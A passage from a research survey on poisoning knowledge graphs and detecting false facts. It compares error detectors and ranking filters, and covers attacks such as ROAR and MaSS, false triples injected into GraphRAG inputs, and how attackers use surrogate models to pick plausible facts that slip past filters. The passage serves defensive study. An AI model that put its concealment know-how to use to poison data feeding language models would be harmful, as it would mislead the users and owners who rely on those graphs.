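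The CRIAGE paper tested error detection by planting one false neighbour beside each of 100 facts and retraining DistMult on the graph with the errors in it. CRIAGE identified the false neighbour in 42% of cases when its head and relation were both random, and in 55% when only the head was random. With two guesses, these figures rose to 62% and 76% respectively.

Picking the neighbour with the lowest plausibility score instead found the error in 16% of cases in the first setting and 26% in the second, compared with 19.7% for picking a neighbour at random. The scores probably did poorly because DistMult had trained on the false triples, and training raises the score of every triple in the graph. A defender can avoid this by scoring each new fact with a model trained before the fact was added.

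The test favoured CRIAGE because Pezeshkpour and colleagues assumed that each neighbourhood contained exactly one error. The success rate of random guessing implies that there were only about five candidates. In a real graph most neighbourhoods would contain no error, or several, and a rule that always picks the least influential neighbour would then often flag a true fact. The test gives no false alarm rate. The rule is also better suited to accidental errors than to injected facts, since a false fact planted to support another will have a large influence on it if the attack works.

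### Random swaps and more plausible errors

A detector's results depend heavily on how the researchers made the errors. When Zhang and colleagues introduced CAGED, they pointed out that real errors are often less absurd than random swaps. They gave the example of (Bruce Lee, place of birth, China), which is false because Lee was born in San Francisco's Chinatown.

Liu, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Knowledge Graph Error Detection with Contrastive Confidence Adaption*, measured the difference by planting three kinds of error in FB15K-237 and WN18RR:

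- Random errors replace the head, the relation or the tail of a true triple at random.
- Similar errors replace the tail with another entity that occurs as a tail of the same relation. The program favours entities whose descriptions are close in meaning to that of the original.
- "Adversarial" errors are wrong predictions by TransE. The researchers trained it on part of the graph, had it predict missing entities in the rest, and took wrong answers from its top ten.

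The name of the third kind of error is misleading. These errors are mistakes made by the type of model people use to build and complete graphs, rather than choices made by an attacker trying to get a particular fact past a particular filter.

Liu and colleagues also built a detector, CCA, that compares text with graph structure. It hides the head or tail of a triple and tries to reconstruct it twice, once with the language model BERT, using the names and descriptions of the other parts, and once with a second network, using the links around them. The worse the reconstructions, the more suspicious the triple. CCA also trains the two networks to produce similar vectors and treats a difference between them as a further sign of error.

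The text helps most with entities that have few links. For example, CCA ranked the planted error (Lauren Tom, place of birth, Buenos Aires) among the most suspicious 2.2% of triples. CAGED, which uses only the graph's structure, ranked it 35.1% of the way down the list and would have missed it at any reasonable cut-off.

The next table shows the share of planted errors that four detectors found when each kind of error made up 5% of the graph and each detector flagged 5% of it. KG-BERT classifies a triple as true or false using only the text of its names and descriptions.

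| Detector | FB15K-237: random | similar | TransE's mistakes | WN18RR: random | similar | TransE's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 72.6% | 30.4% | 12.5% | 43.4% | 35.1% | 31.4% |
| CAGED | 75.8% | 33.1% | 12.6% | 48.6% | 38.8% | 37.3% |
| KG-BERT | 67.4% | 33.6% | 19.9% | 80.6% | 63.3% | 59.9% |
| CCA | 76.8% | 45.3% | 24.0% | 80.7% | 65.7% | 54.5% |

On FB15K-237, CAGED found three quarters of the random errors but only a third of the similar ones and an eighth of the false triples that TransE had scored well. It was bound to do poorly on this last kind because its confidence formula includes TransE's distance. CCA and KG-BERT did better on them, probably because they use text, which TransE did not, but CCA still missed 76%.

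The results differed on WN18RR because its entities have fewer than five links on average, compared with about 45 in FB15K-237. The structural detectors found fewer than half of even the random errors, and CCA's advantage came almost entirely from text. In a test that mixed the three kinds of error equally, CCA found 73.3% of the errors. It still found 72.6% without the structural reconstruction, but only 42.3% without the textual one.

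Some of the planted "errors" may also be true. TransE's top ten predictions are likely to include true facts missing from the graph, like the unlisted Quebec towns that ranked above Rosemère. Swapping a person's profession for a similar one can likewise produce a true statement, since many people have two. A detector that accepts such a triple is right, but the test counts it as a miss. The real detection rates for the harder kinds of error may therefore be somewhat higher than those in the table.

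The choice of errors also makes figures from different papers hard to compare. The CAGED paper reported that its detector found 59.5% of planted errors on FB15K-237. Liu and colleagues tested CAGED on the same graph with the same share of errors, and it found 46.7% of the errors in their mixture and between 12.6% and 75.8% on the separate kinds.

In *TRIC*, Senaratne, Omran and colleagues (2023) presented a program of the same name that plants errors more systematically. It can produce fifteen types of error, and the user chooses which types to include and how many of each. By default it corrupts 1% of the triples, split equally among the types. Given a triple in which person A is married to person B, it can replace A with another person or with an entity of a different type, such as the moon. It can also change the relation to "has child" or "lives in", or add a new link between two unconnected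 entities. Several types of error involve plain values instead of entities, such as a date of birth for London or a name where a date belongs.

This control would let researchers report a detection rate for each type of error. A single average over TRIC's default mixture would mostly reflect how well a detector handles nonsensical facts, such as a marriage to the moon. The error types that keep entities in sensible roles are the most relevant to a defender worried about injected facts. But TRIC still picks the replacement at random from the suitable entities, while an attacker can look for the most convincing one. Senaratne and colleagues presented TRIC without testing any detectors on its output.

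### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors have improved on CAGED, but not by much when they use only the graph's structure. Wu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *ADKGD*, trained two networks side by side, one that represents the entities and relation separately and one that represents the triple as a whole. An extra penalty in training keeps the two networks' scores close together. With 5% planted errors and 5% of triples flagged, they measured the following detection rates:

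| Detector | Uses text | FB15K-237 | WN18RR | NELL-995 (h25 version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGED | no | 65.6% | 48.2% | 61.4% |
| ADKGD | no | 65.9% | 56.0% | 65.0% |
| CCA | yes | 70.9% | 66.0% | about 72% |

ADKGD's only large gain over CAGED was on WN18RR, and CCA, which is from 2023 but uses text, still did better than ADKGD on all three graphs. These are the best recent figures for the standard test with 5% errors. They suggest that a good detector now finds about two thirds to three quarters of the planted errors, and that about 30% of the triples it flags are actually true.

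Wu and colleagues also showed that precision depends strongly on the number of errors. They flagged 5% of the triples in four versions of NELL-995. When errors made up 5% of the graph, average precision was 66.2%. It rose to 90.8% with 10% errors and 96.5% with 15%, simply because there were more errors to find. With only a few dozen injected facts in a large graph, precision would be far below 66.2%.

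Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) used language models as detectors in *Harnessing Diverse Perspectives*. Their system, MAKGED, has four copies of Llama 2, each trained to judge a triple from a different part of its surroundings: the links leading out of the head, into the head, out of the tail or into the tail. If the four disagree, they exchange arguments for up to three rounds and then vote. Another model settles ties, which occurred in about 12% of cases.

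Li and colleagues made about 30% of the triples false by swapping in similar entities and relations. MAKGED classified 77.5% of triples correctly on FB15K and 82.8% on WN18RR. Calling every triple true would have been right about 70% of the time, and CAGED did worse than that on both graphs, with 60.9% and 65.4%. KG-BERT, a much simpler text model from 2019, reached 76.8% and 81.6%, so MAKGED's four models and their discussions added only about one percentage point. MAKGED also needs labelled errors for training, and Li and colleagues used 80% of each dataset for this. Defenders seldom have such labels, especially for the facts that a new attacker will choose.

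Li and colleagues also report 76.9% precision and 72.5% recall on FB15K. These figures are probably averages over the true and false classes, because the accuracy would have to be about 85% if they referred to the false triples alone. They cannot be compared with the other detectors' detection rates.

A test from November 2026 gave much lower results. In *SERAG*, Moncla, Salazar and colleagues (2026) used ICEWS18, a graph of political events taken from the news. They had the language model GPT-4.1 write historically, geographically or logically implausible events. Each false event could use only entities and relations that appeared in the graph on the same day, so a detector could not succeed just by spotting unfamiliar names. False events made up 10% of the test.

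Their detector, SERAG, averages a score based on the wording of the triple and a score based on the links around its entities. At the cut-off that worked best on separate validation data, it caught 45.1% of the false events with a precision of 30.8%, and it also flagged roughly one real event in nine. When the researchers trained it on earlier days and tested it on later ones, as a defender would have to, it caught 38.9% with a precision of 26.2%.

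Moncla and colleagues compared detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all cut-offs. Random guessing would score 0.10 on this test. SERAG scored 0.321 with randomly divided data and 0.258 with later events, while an adapted version of CCA scored only 0.145 and 0.142. The comparison puts CCA at a disadvantage, because ICEWS18 lacks the entity descriptions that CCA uses, and SERAG learned from labelled false events while CCA did not. The researchers did not have experts check that every generated event was false. But GPT-4.1 was told to make the events implausible, and the best detector still missed more than half of them.

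## From scores to a filter: ranking facts, choosing a cut-off and paying for it in true facts

The detectors described so far sort facts by how suspicious they look. To protect a graph, its owner also has to decide where to draw the line and what to do with the facts on the wrong side of it. A ranking filter does this in five steps:

1. Train an embedding model on the whole graph.
2. Compute the plausibility score of every fact in the graph.
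3. Sort the facts by score.
4. Remove the lowest m%.
5. Retrain the model on the remaining facts.

The last step is necessary because the removed facts helped to shape the vectors of the first model.

The owner has to choose m without knowing how many facts are false. A percentage cut-off deletes as many facts from a clean graph as from a poisoned one. A fixed score cut-off, such as "remove everything below 2", could leave a clean graph intact, but retraining the model changes the scores, so the owner would have to reset the cut-off each time.

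### One cut-off or one for each relation

Sorting all facts into one list makes sense only if scores mean the same thing for every relation. In the earlier example, even false "causes" triples scored higher than true "treats" triples. With those scores, removing the lowest-scoring 10% of a graph with 100 "treats" facts and 900 "causes" facts would delete every "treats" fact and keep every false "causes" fact.

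*On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction* (2020) points out that standard ranking tests do not penalise a model whose scores for different questions have quite different ranges, because the tests compare only the candidates for a single question at a time.

*Ranking vs. Classifying* (Speranskaya, Schmitt and Roth, 2021) tested how well models accept or reject facts. In its test, built from Freebase, half of the questions had no right answer in the graph, and for those the model should have accepted nothing. The paper reported F1, which combines the share of accepted facts that are true with the share of true facts that the model accepts, and is 1 for a perfect model. ConvE, an embedding model that uses a neural network, had an F1 of 0.134 with one cut-off for the whole graph and 0.204 with one per relation. ComplEx's MRR of 0.293 was not far below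 ConvE's 0.321, but its F1 was 0.021 with a single cut-off and 0.190 with one per relation.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the best cut-offs ranged from 0.1 for some relations to 1 for others. With a single cut-off of 0.7, ComplEx accepted the false facts that the US dollar and the euro have Meryl Streep as their currency. Its separate cut-off for that relation was 1, which excluded both false facts but also every true fact of that relation.

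Changing the model helped too. When Speranskaya and colleagues let TransE learn for each relation how far a tail may lie from its expected position, F1 with separate cut-offs rose from 0.161 to 0.220, which is still low for choosing which facts enter a graph.

Some relations often lack labelled examples. Tabacof and Costabello had cut-offs for only 7 of the 13 relations in FB13 and 33 of the 39 in YAGO39K. *A survey of embedding models of entities and relationships* (2017) describes maximising accuracy as the standard way to choose cut-offs. This works if about half of the labelled triples are false. If only one fact in 10,000 is false, a filter that flags nothing is 99.99% accurate, so maximising accuracy on a realistic sample could produce such a filter.

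An owner without labels can instead remove the lowest-scoring m% of facts within each relation. In the example above, a 10% cut would delete 10 "treats" facts and 90 "causes" facts. However, this assumes that false facts are spread evenly across relations. If an attacker injected 100 of a relation's 500 facts, a 10% cut would remove at most 50 of those 100.

Another option is to sort facts by rank among their alternatives instead of by score. This puts all relations on a common scale, but raw ranks penalise facts like the one about Rosemère, which have many true alternatives.

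### The cost in true facts

Suppose an attacker has injected 100 facts into a graph of 1,000,000, and the other 999,900 are true. A filter with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% flags 80 injected facts and 49,995 true ones, so only about one in 626 flagged facts is false. For half of the flagged facts to be false, the filter would need a false alarm rate of 0.008%, or one true fact in 12,500.

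A percentage cut-off has the same problem. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% deletes 100,000 facts, and even if these include all 100 injected facts, the other 99,900 are true. Removing the lowest 1% deletes at least 9,900 true facts. A cut-off of 0.01% would match the number of injected facts, but it would remove exactly those facts only if they all scored lower than every true fact.

These figures exclude accidental errors. In a graph that software extracted from text, many of the flagged facts that weren't injected would also be false. That would raise the filter's precision, but not the number of injected facts it caught.

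Deleting true facts does the most damage to answers that depend on chains of facts. If the filter deleted facts at random, a chain of three links would have a 73% chance of surviving a 10% cut (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and a 34% chance of surviving a 30% cut. In practice the losses would fall more heavily on obscure entities. An embedding model can sometimes infer a deleted link from the facts that remain, but a program that only follows stored links cannot.

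### Deletion, lower weights and human review

TransT and AEKE keep suspicious facts instead of deleting them, but give them less weight in training. A mistake then does less harm, because a true fact with half its normal weight still contributes to training. The gains in tests have been modest. *SCEF* (2019) presents a method of this kind that improved accuracy at telling true triples from false ones by 0.9%, 1.0% and 2.0% on three increasingly noisy versions of FB15K.

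Lower weights also protect only the embedding model. If a program reads links directly from the graph, or passes them to a language model as text, an injected fact has its full effect unless the program uses the weight.

Human review avoids most of the wrongful deletions but is slow. At one minute per fact, checking the 50,075 flagged facts would take about 835 hours, or 21 working weeks of 40 hours, to find 80 injected facts. Plausible medical claims are likely to take longer, because a reviewer may have to trace them back to their source. Sending only borderline cases to people saves some time, but in the test by Cavalleri and colleagues, nearly half of the candidates still fell into the zone for human review.

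### When the model has already learned from the injected fact

The contamination problem is that the five-step filter trains its model on the graph it is supposed to clean, so the scores of injected facts rise along with those of the other facts.

The earlier DistMult example shows how it happens. A triple in the graph scored 1.5, and a corrupted version of it, with a different tail, scored 3. Suppose the triple in the graph is an injected fact. The training program treats it as true, so each update adds 0.425 to its score and subtracts 0.425 from that of the corrupted version, even if only the tails' vectors change. After three updates the injected fact scores 2.775 and the corrupted version 1.725, so the penalty is zero and the model scores the false triple higher.

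The scores are still useful when the model has trained on contaminated data. In the tests with planted errors, TransE had trained on the errors and still found far more of them than random flagging would. A randomly swapped triple conflicts with many true facts about the same entities, and the model cannot fit them all well. The danger is greater when several injected facts support one another. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes the same weakness in other kinds of machine learning, where anomaly detectors tend to overfit their training data, so an attacker can evade some of them by placing poisoned examples close together.

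Scoring each new fact before admitting it avoids the problem, but requires a model trained on an older, trusted copy of the graph. According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks and defences, few methods for cleaning training data use a clean reference set like this, and most rely entirely on data that may be poisoned.

Scoring facts before admitting them also makes human review more practical. If a graph receives 1,000 new facts a day, a false alarm rate of 5% gives reviewers about 50 facts to check each day. The filter would still flag as many facts per million, but reviewers would see each new fact at most once and could stop a false one before anyone used it. Early detection is useful because later stages may not reveal errors. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports that language models given wrong triples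 gave no sign that anything was wrong. Those triples came from unrelated questions, so the experiment did not measure how much harm a deliberate attacker could do.

A model has no vector for an entity that was not in the trusted copy, so it cannot score the first facts about a new drug without extra information, such as a description. The model also becomes outdated unless the owner retrains it on newly admitted facts, but if an injected fact has passed the filter, retraining on it can raise the scores of later injected facts. Using an older copy of the graph as the trusted one doesn't rule out this problem, because that copy may already contain false facts.

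The owner can check some facts against a reference that is not learned from the graph. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a system that compares numerical claims in a graph of building rules with a frozen table of official values, and removes links that contradict the table. Injected facts cannot change the table, but the check works only for values the table contains.

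### The ROAR tests

Xi, Pang and colleagues tested the ranking filter against ROAR, an attack on systems that answer questions by combining several facts, in a 2021 preprint, *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*. The same group published fuller results in a 2023 paper, *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues).

The systems represent a question as a vector and return the entities whose vectors are closest to it. A security analyst might ask which software vulnerability explains an incident, or a doctor might ask which disease fits a patient's symptoms. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as "sore throat", and tries to make every question that contains it return a chosen answer, such as "cold", without changing the answers to other questions.

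In the 2023 paper, the attacker had 50% to 70% of the facts in the target graph and trained a surrogate model on them. The attack first adjusted vectors in the surrogate until questions with the trigger gave the chosen answer. It then selected 100 false facts that would push a model's vectors towards those positions. It measured how well each candidate would do this with a fitness formula:

fitness(h, r, t) = −distance(expected position of the tail, given h and r; actual position of t)

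This is TransE's score with a neural network in place of the addition. The attack discarded combinations of entity types that did not occur with the relation, and injected the candidates with the highest fitness. The filter in the 2023 paper applies the same formula to every fact in the graph and removes the facts with the lowest fitness. The preprint's attack and filter also share a formula, which is the same distance without the minus sign.

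The attack and the filter share a formula but apply it to different vectors, so an injected fact is not guaranteed to pass. The attack computes fitness with the adjusted vectors of its surrogate, and the filter uses those of the defender's model. A model trained on a clean graph might score the injected facts poorly. But the defender's model has trained on the poisoned graph, and the injected facts are meant to move its vectors towards positions where those facts fit. The more successful the attack, the better its facts should score, and the less likely the filter is to remove them.

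This problem arises whenever an attacker selects facts by the defender's own criterion, so a filter that scores facts differently from the attacker may avoid it. *TRIS* (2026) takes this approach with documents instead of graph facts. It re-examines retrieved passages using a model with a different architecture from the model the attacker optimised against.

In the preprint, Xi and colleagues tested cuts of up to 10% on two graphs and called the gain in protection marginal. On a graph of cyber threats, the cut slightly weakened the attack but also slightly worsened answers to questions without the trigger. On a graph of drugs, diseases and genes, it slightly improved answers to such questions. The researchers attributed the difference to density, since the drug graph had about 14 times as many links per entity and could lose some with less harm.

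The preprint also reports combining a 1% cut with training on deliberately misleading questions. This weakened the attacks much more than the filter did alone, but did not stop them. It lowered performance on questions without the trigger by 0.02 on the threat graph and raised it by 0.04 on the drug graph. Most of the added protection probably came from the training. The training targets a version of ROAR in which the attacker also adds misleading evidence to the questions, and the preprint describes it as inherently ineffective against an attacker who only injects facts.

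The 2023 paper tested larger cuts. The table shows Hits@5 on questions without the trigger.

| Questions | Nothing removed | Lowest 10% removed | Lowest 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability (threat graph) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Diagnosis (medical graph) | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| General knowledge (Freebase) | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

Removing 30% of the facts lowered Hits@5 by 0.28, 0.20 and 0.22. The order of these drops fits the preprint's explanation, since the threat graph has about 6 facts per entity, Freebase about 41 and the medical graph about 66. But three graphs with three different models are weak evidence for that explanation, and this time even the densest graph did worse after losing 10% of its facts.

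The injected facts had raised the share of vulnerability questions with the trigger that had the attacker's answer in the top five from 0.05 to 0.55. Increasing the cut from 10% to 30% lowered this share by 0.23, but it also lowered the share of other vulnerability questions with the right answer in the top five by 0.21, so users lost nearly as much as the attacker did. If the 10% cut had no effect on the attack, the 30% cut would have left the attacker's share at 0.32, about six times its level before the attack. The filter had less effect when the attacker also added misleading evidence to the questions.

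The threat graph contains 996,000 facts, about as many as the graph in the base-rate example. A 30% cut deletes about 299,000 facts to remove at most 100 injected ones. Xi and colleagues measured the effect on answers rather than how many injected facts the filter caught. A comparison with random deletion would make the result easier to interpret, since deleting 30% of facts at random would also remove about 30 of the 100 injected ones. Part of the drop in the attack's success may therefore be unrelated to the ranking.

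### Tests from 2026

*Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter without the contamination problem. In this study, the owner of a graph plants false facts so that anyone who steals a copy gets wrong answers. Each item carries an encrypted tag that marks it as real or false, and the owner uses a secret key to remove the false ones. A thief without the key has to rely on a filter.

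The researchers added 252,145 false triples to MetaQA, a graph about films. They used a link prediction model to find high-ranking wrong answers. They also used a language model to invent entities, and gave these copies of a real entity's links. From these candidates, they chose those that changed a question-answering system's answers the most.

They then gave the thief an unrealistic advantage, a TransE model trained on the graph before the false triples were added. Filtering with this model removed only 19.8% of them. A detector of unusual graph structure caught 4.1%, a detector of inconsistencies in meaning caught 3.3%, and one that combined both kinds of evidence caught 5.5%. Before filtering, the false triples spoiled 94.7% of the answers the system had got right with the clean graph. After the TransE filter, they still spoiled 82.3%.

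A defender could have the same advantage as the thief by scoring new facts, before admitting them, with a model trained on a trusted copy of the graph. The result therefore suggests that a clean model is not enough when the false facts are plausible. However, it is only a partial measure of such a filter, because Wang and colleagues do not report how many true facts the filter removed. A stricter cut-off would have caught more false triples but also removed more true ones.

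Some of the "false" triples may also have been true. The selection rule excluded only one known answer at a time, so for a film with several actors it could have picked another cast member. A model trained on the original graph would also have had no learned vectors for the invented entities. The 19.8% may therefore understate what a similar filter could do against false facts about known entities.

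*BadSKP* (2026) tested a filter that scores text instead of triples. The filter removes text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly. It was tested against an attack on language models that receive part of a graph as vectors. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell noticeably with the filter on. The paper suggests that the filter may have removed harmless entries by mistake, because many are short or structured and do not read like natural sentences.

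## Why facts chosen for realism pass the filter

An attacker who expects a ranking filter faces a constrained optimisation problem. Among all the false facts that would pass, the attacker wants the one that does the most harm:

maximise effect(f), subject to score(f) ≥ c

Here f is a false fact, c is the filter's cut-off, and the effect is any measure of the attacker's success, such as how far the score of a target fact moves. Choosing facts this way is called concealment. Suppose an attacker has three candidates:

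| Candidate | Effect | Percentile of plausibility | 10% cut-off | 40% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 3rd | removed | removed |
| B | 0.7 | 35th | passes | removed |
| C | 0.2 | 80th | passes | passes |

A candidate's percentile is the share of facts already in the graph that it outscores, which is 35% for B. Without a filter, the attacker would inject A. A 10% cut-off rules out A, so the attacker injects B and keeps 78% of A's effect (0.7/0.9). A 40% cut-off leaves only C, which has 22% of A's effect, but it also deletes 40% of the graph's facts. Raising the cut-off from 10% to 30% deletes another fifth of the graph's facts without weakening the attack, because B still passes.

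In both cases the filter's detection rate is zero, because the attacker never submits a fact that the filter would flag, yet it prevents 22% or 78% of the possible harm. A test that injected only candidate A would give a detection rate of 100% for the 10% cut-off, although an adaptive attacker, who knows or can imitate the filter, could still do 78% of the harm. Evaluating a filter therefore requires measuring the remaining harm as well as the detection rate. The remaining harm is the largest effect among the facts that pass, as a share of the largest effect without a filter.

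Measuring it requires a pool of candidates, and the result is a lower limit because a real attacker may find a better fact than the testers did. Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) point out in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* that an attacker who adds facts around one entity can combine it with every relation and every other entity. On FB15K-237, this gives a pool of about 3.4 million candidates. If one of them had an effect of 0.68 and stood at the 60th percentile, the 40% cut-off in the example would leave 76% of the best effect instead of 22%. How much a filter helps therefore depends on whether the most harmful facts tend to be implausible, which varies with the attacker's goal.

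### Attacks that aim to do general damage

An untargeted attack is designed to make a model's predictions worse overall, rather than to change particular ones. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, developed one that deliberately adds implausible facts. They write that the additions "should ideally possess minimal plausibility".

The attack learns rules from the graph, such as "a person born in a city was born in the country where the city is". It takes the rules with the lowest confidence, damages them further by swapping one relation for another, and adds facts that follow from the damaged rules. A model that trains on these facts may learn the bad rules.

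Zhao and colleagues added false facts equal to 10% of the graph, which is about 27,200 facts on FB15K-237. Hits@10, the share of correct answers ranked in the top ten, fell from 48.2% to 42.3% for TransE and from 40.4% to 38.3% for DistMult. Random additions lowered TransE to 44.3% and did not harm DistMult. CompGCN, a neural network that passes information along the graph's links, barely changed (53.3% to 53.0%). Before the attack, it had the highest Hits@10 of any model except one that learns rules itself.

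Facts like these should be easier to catch than carefully chosen ones, although Zhao and colleagues did not test a detector. However, their own example of an added fact is (James Cameron, born in, USA), which is false, since Cameron was born in Canada, but not absurd. The attack also worked better when the swapped-in relation often occurred with the same entities. With a random relation, TransE's Hits@10 fell only to 46.1%. Even an attack that aims for implausible facts therefore seems to need some coherence.

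Memariani, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind The Margins*, measured the link between plausibility and damage more directly. Raw scores cannot be compared across relations, so they used a margin that compares a fact only with other possible answers to the same query. For (metformin, treats, ?), the model scores every entity that the graph does not already list as an answer, and the boundary is the score that only the top 1% of them exceed. A tail's margin is its score minus the boundary, so if the boundary is 2, a tail that scores 3 has a margin of 1 and a tail that scores 0.5 has a margin of −1.5.

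The researchers added unlisted facts from five margin levels, in amounts equal to 2% to 10% of the training facts, and retrained six embedding models on seven graphs. The most damaging additions usually had low margins, while the largest improvements came most often from additions with the highest margins. On CoDEx-S, a graph of general knowledge, additions raised DistMult's MRR by up to 11.4%.

One likely reason is that some high-margin additions are true facts that the graph lacks. The study did not establish how many, so it cannot separate the effect of plausible false facts from that of missing true ones. Individual results are also erratic. With the Keci model on FB15K-237, the worst additions lowered the MRR by 20.2% when they equalled 4% of the training facts, but by only 2.7% at 6%. The general pattern is more reliable than any single result because it is based on many combinations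 of model and graph.

When an attacker wants to degrade the whole model, even a low cut-off on plausibility scores removes the most damaging facts, and the facts that pass may do little harm or even improve the model.

### Attacks with a particular goal

To make a model predict one particular falsehood, the attack in *MaSS* (You, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) adds a path of connecting facts that makes the falsehood look like a natural conclusion. For example, an attacker who wants the model to predict that a drug treats a disease might add one fact linking the drug to a protein and another linking the protein to the disease. The attacker doesn't need to add the false conclusion itself, so a filter that inspects only stored facts never scores it.

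The attack does not need access to the target model. Without that access, according to the theory in *MaSS*, its success depends on how plausible the facts along the path are. The search algorithm looks for paths that promote the false conclusion, make sense for the types of entity involved, and leave the model's other predictions intact. *MaSS* reports that the attack was effective and stealthy in tests on six embedding models, meaning that the models continued to work normally on other queries.

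They did not define stealth as passing a filter, so their result does not directly measure detection rates. But if plausible paths are the effective ones, the attacker has no reason to choose facts that a filter would remove. In the earlier example, the candidate with the greatest effect would then rank at the 80th percentile for plausibility rather than the 3rd, and deleting the least plausible 40% of the graph would not reduce the harm.

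False facts can also do harm without changing a model's vectors. In a GraphRAG system, the language model reads stored facts as text, and a single false one may be enough to spoil an answer. Wang and colleagues, who planted false facts to make stolen graphs useless, found that planting four per chosen entity instead of one did very little extra harm. Picking at random from their plausible candidates, instead of choosing the most harmful, reduced the share of spoiled answers by only 10% to 15%. An attacker on such a system could therefore concentrate on realism and lose little of the effect.

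### What the attacker has to know

To solve the optimisation problem, an attacker needs to estimate which facts will pass. Matching entity types is easy, because the graph shows which types occur at each end of a relation. Estimating the plausibility score is harder and usually requires a surrogate model.

The surrogate does not have to match the defender's model exactly. In *Mind The Margins*, Memariani and colleagues repeated their experiments with facts chosen without the target model's scores. To choose them, they trained several other embedding models, converted each model's margins to percentiles, and averaged the percentiles. The patterns were broadly the same. With additions equal to 10% of FB15K-237, facts chosen this way did more damage to four of the six models than those chosen with the target's own scores. ROAR similarly imitated the filter by selecting facts with the same formula.

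The attacker needs a large part of the graph to train surrogate models on. Anyone can download Wikidata, but a hospital or a drug company can keep its graph private.

Uncertainty about the cut-off also helps the defender. Suppose the attacker in the first example thinks that cut-offs of 10% and 40% are equally likely. Injecting B has an expected effect of 0.35, compared with a certain 0.2 for C, so B is the better choice even though the filter will catch it half the time. C is better only if the chance of the lenient cut-off is below two in seven. A secret cut-off therefore either produces some detections or pushes the attacker towards a weaker fact. Secrecy is much less useful if the attacker can keep trying without penalty, since each rejection narrows down where the cut-off lies.

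### Should a service publish its scores?

Some prediction services return a plausibility score with each answer. In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani, Sharma and colleagues from the same Paderborn group examined how these scores could help an attacker who can edit the graph choose which true facts to corrupt. They sorted the training facts by score and divided them into ten equal bands. They then took facts from one band and replaced the head, relation or tail of each with a random alternative. They corrupted 2%, 4% or 6% of all training facts, retrained eight embedding models on five graphs, and repeated each setting with six random seeds.

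The most damaging band depended on how densely connected the graph was:

- On the three denser graphs, corrupting facts with middle-to-high scores usually did the most damage. The highest-scoring facts mattered less, probably because many other facts support the same patterns.
- On the two sparse graphs, the largest drops more often came from facts with low to middling scores. A low-scoring fact may be one of very few about its entities, so losing it leaves the model with little else to learn from.

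In one of the clearer cases, corrupting 6% of a graph of family relationships lowered TransH's MRR by 20.6% when the false facts came from the most damaging band, and by 5.9% when they were chosen at random. The corresponding drops for DistMult on FB15K-237 were 12.4% and 8.2%.

These comparisons favour the method because they set the best of ten bands against a single random baseline. The best band did more damage than the baseline in 115 of the 120 combinations of graph, model and amount. But even if the scores carried no information, the best of ten would beat a single baseline about ten times in eleven, or in roughly 109 of the 120. The stronger evidence is that the statistically significant drops clustered in the upper bands on all three denser graphs. The researchers conclude that an attacker on such a graph could ignore more than half of the training facts.

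The study shows which facts are worth attacking, but not that the attack could escape a filter. Its random replacements resemble the planted errors that detectors find most easily. Memariani and colleagues suggest, as future work, replacing a selected fact with a false one that scores well. That would combine an influential target with concealment, but the results from random replacements don't show whether it would succeed.

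In *Mind The Margins*, deleting true facts with middling margins usually hurt link prediction more than deleting those with the lowest margins. A filter that removes the lowest-scoring facts may therefore harm an embedding model less than one would expect from the number of deletions. Sparse graphs are an exception, since low-scoring facts can be important there. Programs that read facts directly from the graph also still lose every true fact the filter deletes.

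If a service publishes its model's scores, an attacker can use them to identify which training facts are likely to be influential and to check whether a planned falsehood would pass a filter that uses the same model. Converting the scores to probabilities with the logistic function does not prevent this, because it leaves their order unchanged. The service could instead return ranked answers without scores, which would make it harder to compare facts across queries.

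Even so, keeping scores secret has limited value for a public graph. The researchers did not query a real prediction service in either study. *When Confidence Turns Against You* used scores from a surrogate model trained on the graph, and an attacker could do the same whether or not a service published its scores. Withholding scores makes more sense for a private graph. An owner who wants to show scores to curators could also run the filter on a separate model, so that the published scores are a less accurate guide to what the filter will accept.

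### False facts that evade several detectors

A defender can combine detectors that look for different kinds of oddity, hoping that a fact that passes one will fail another. Wang and colleagues' study of stolen graphs offers some evidence on this. Their method, AURA, mixes wrong answers from a link prediction model with entities that a language model invents, and they also tested each kind alone.

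When the false facts used only invented entities, a detector of unusual graph structure found 20.7% of them. When they were all wrong answers from the link prediction model, a detector of inconsistent meaning found 28.7%. Both detectors did far worse on a mixture of the two kinds. The highest removal rate by any filter tested was 39.8% for a single kind, about twice the highest rate for the mixture.

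The researchers attribute the improvement to the complementary strengths of the two kinds of planted fact, but that cannot be the whole explanation. If each kind kept its own detection rate in the mixture, the meaning detector's 3.3% would imply that at most about 12% of the planted facts were wrong answers from the link prediction model. The structural detector's 4.1% would imply that at most about 20% came from invented entities. Those shares total at most about 32%, not 100%, so mixing the two kinds must have made at least one of them harder to find. Perhaps a detector of unusual patterns is less sensitive to a pattern when fewer facts share it, or the selection step chose different candidates.

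The tests suggest that an attacker can get false facts past several detectors at once. They also show why it is useful to measure the harm that remains after filtering. The TransE filter trained on the clean graph removed about a fifth of the false facts, but 87% of the harm, measured by spoiled answers, remained. An attacker who had chosen facts to pass that filter might have preserved more of the harm.

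### What counts as stealth

Papers on poisoning use the word "stealthy" for several different properties, and an attack can have one of them without the others.

One definition concerns the risk of getting caught. Banerjee, Chu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Stealthy Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on Knowledge Graphs* that an attack has limited value if someone is very likely to notice it, and they criticise earlier work for ignoring this risk. This definition comes closest to what a defender wants to know, but the risk depends on who is looking and with what tools.

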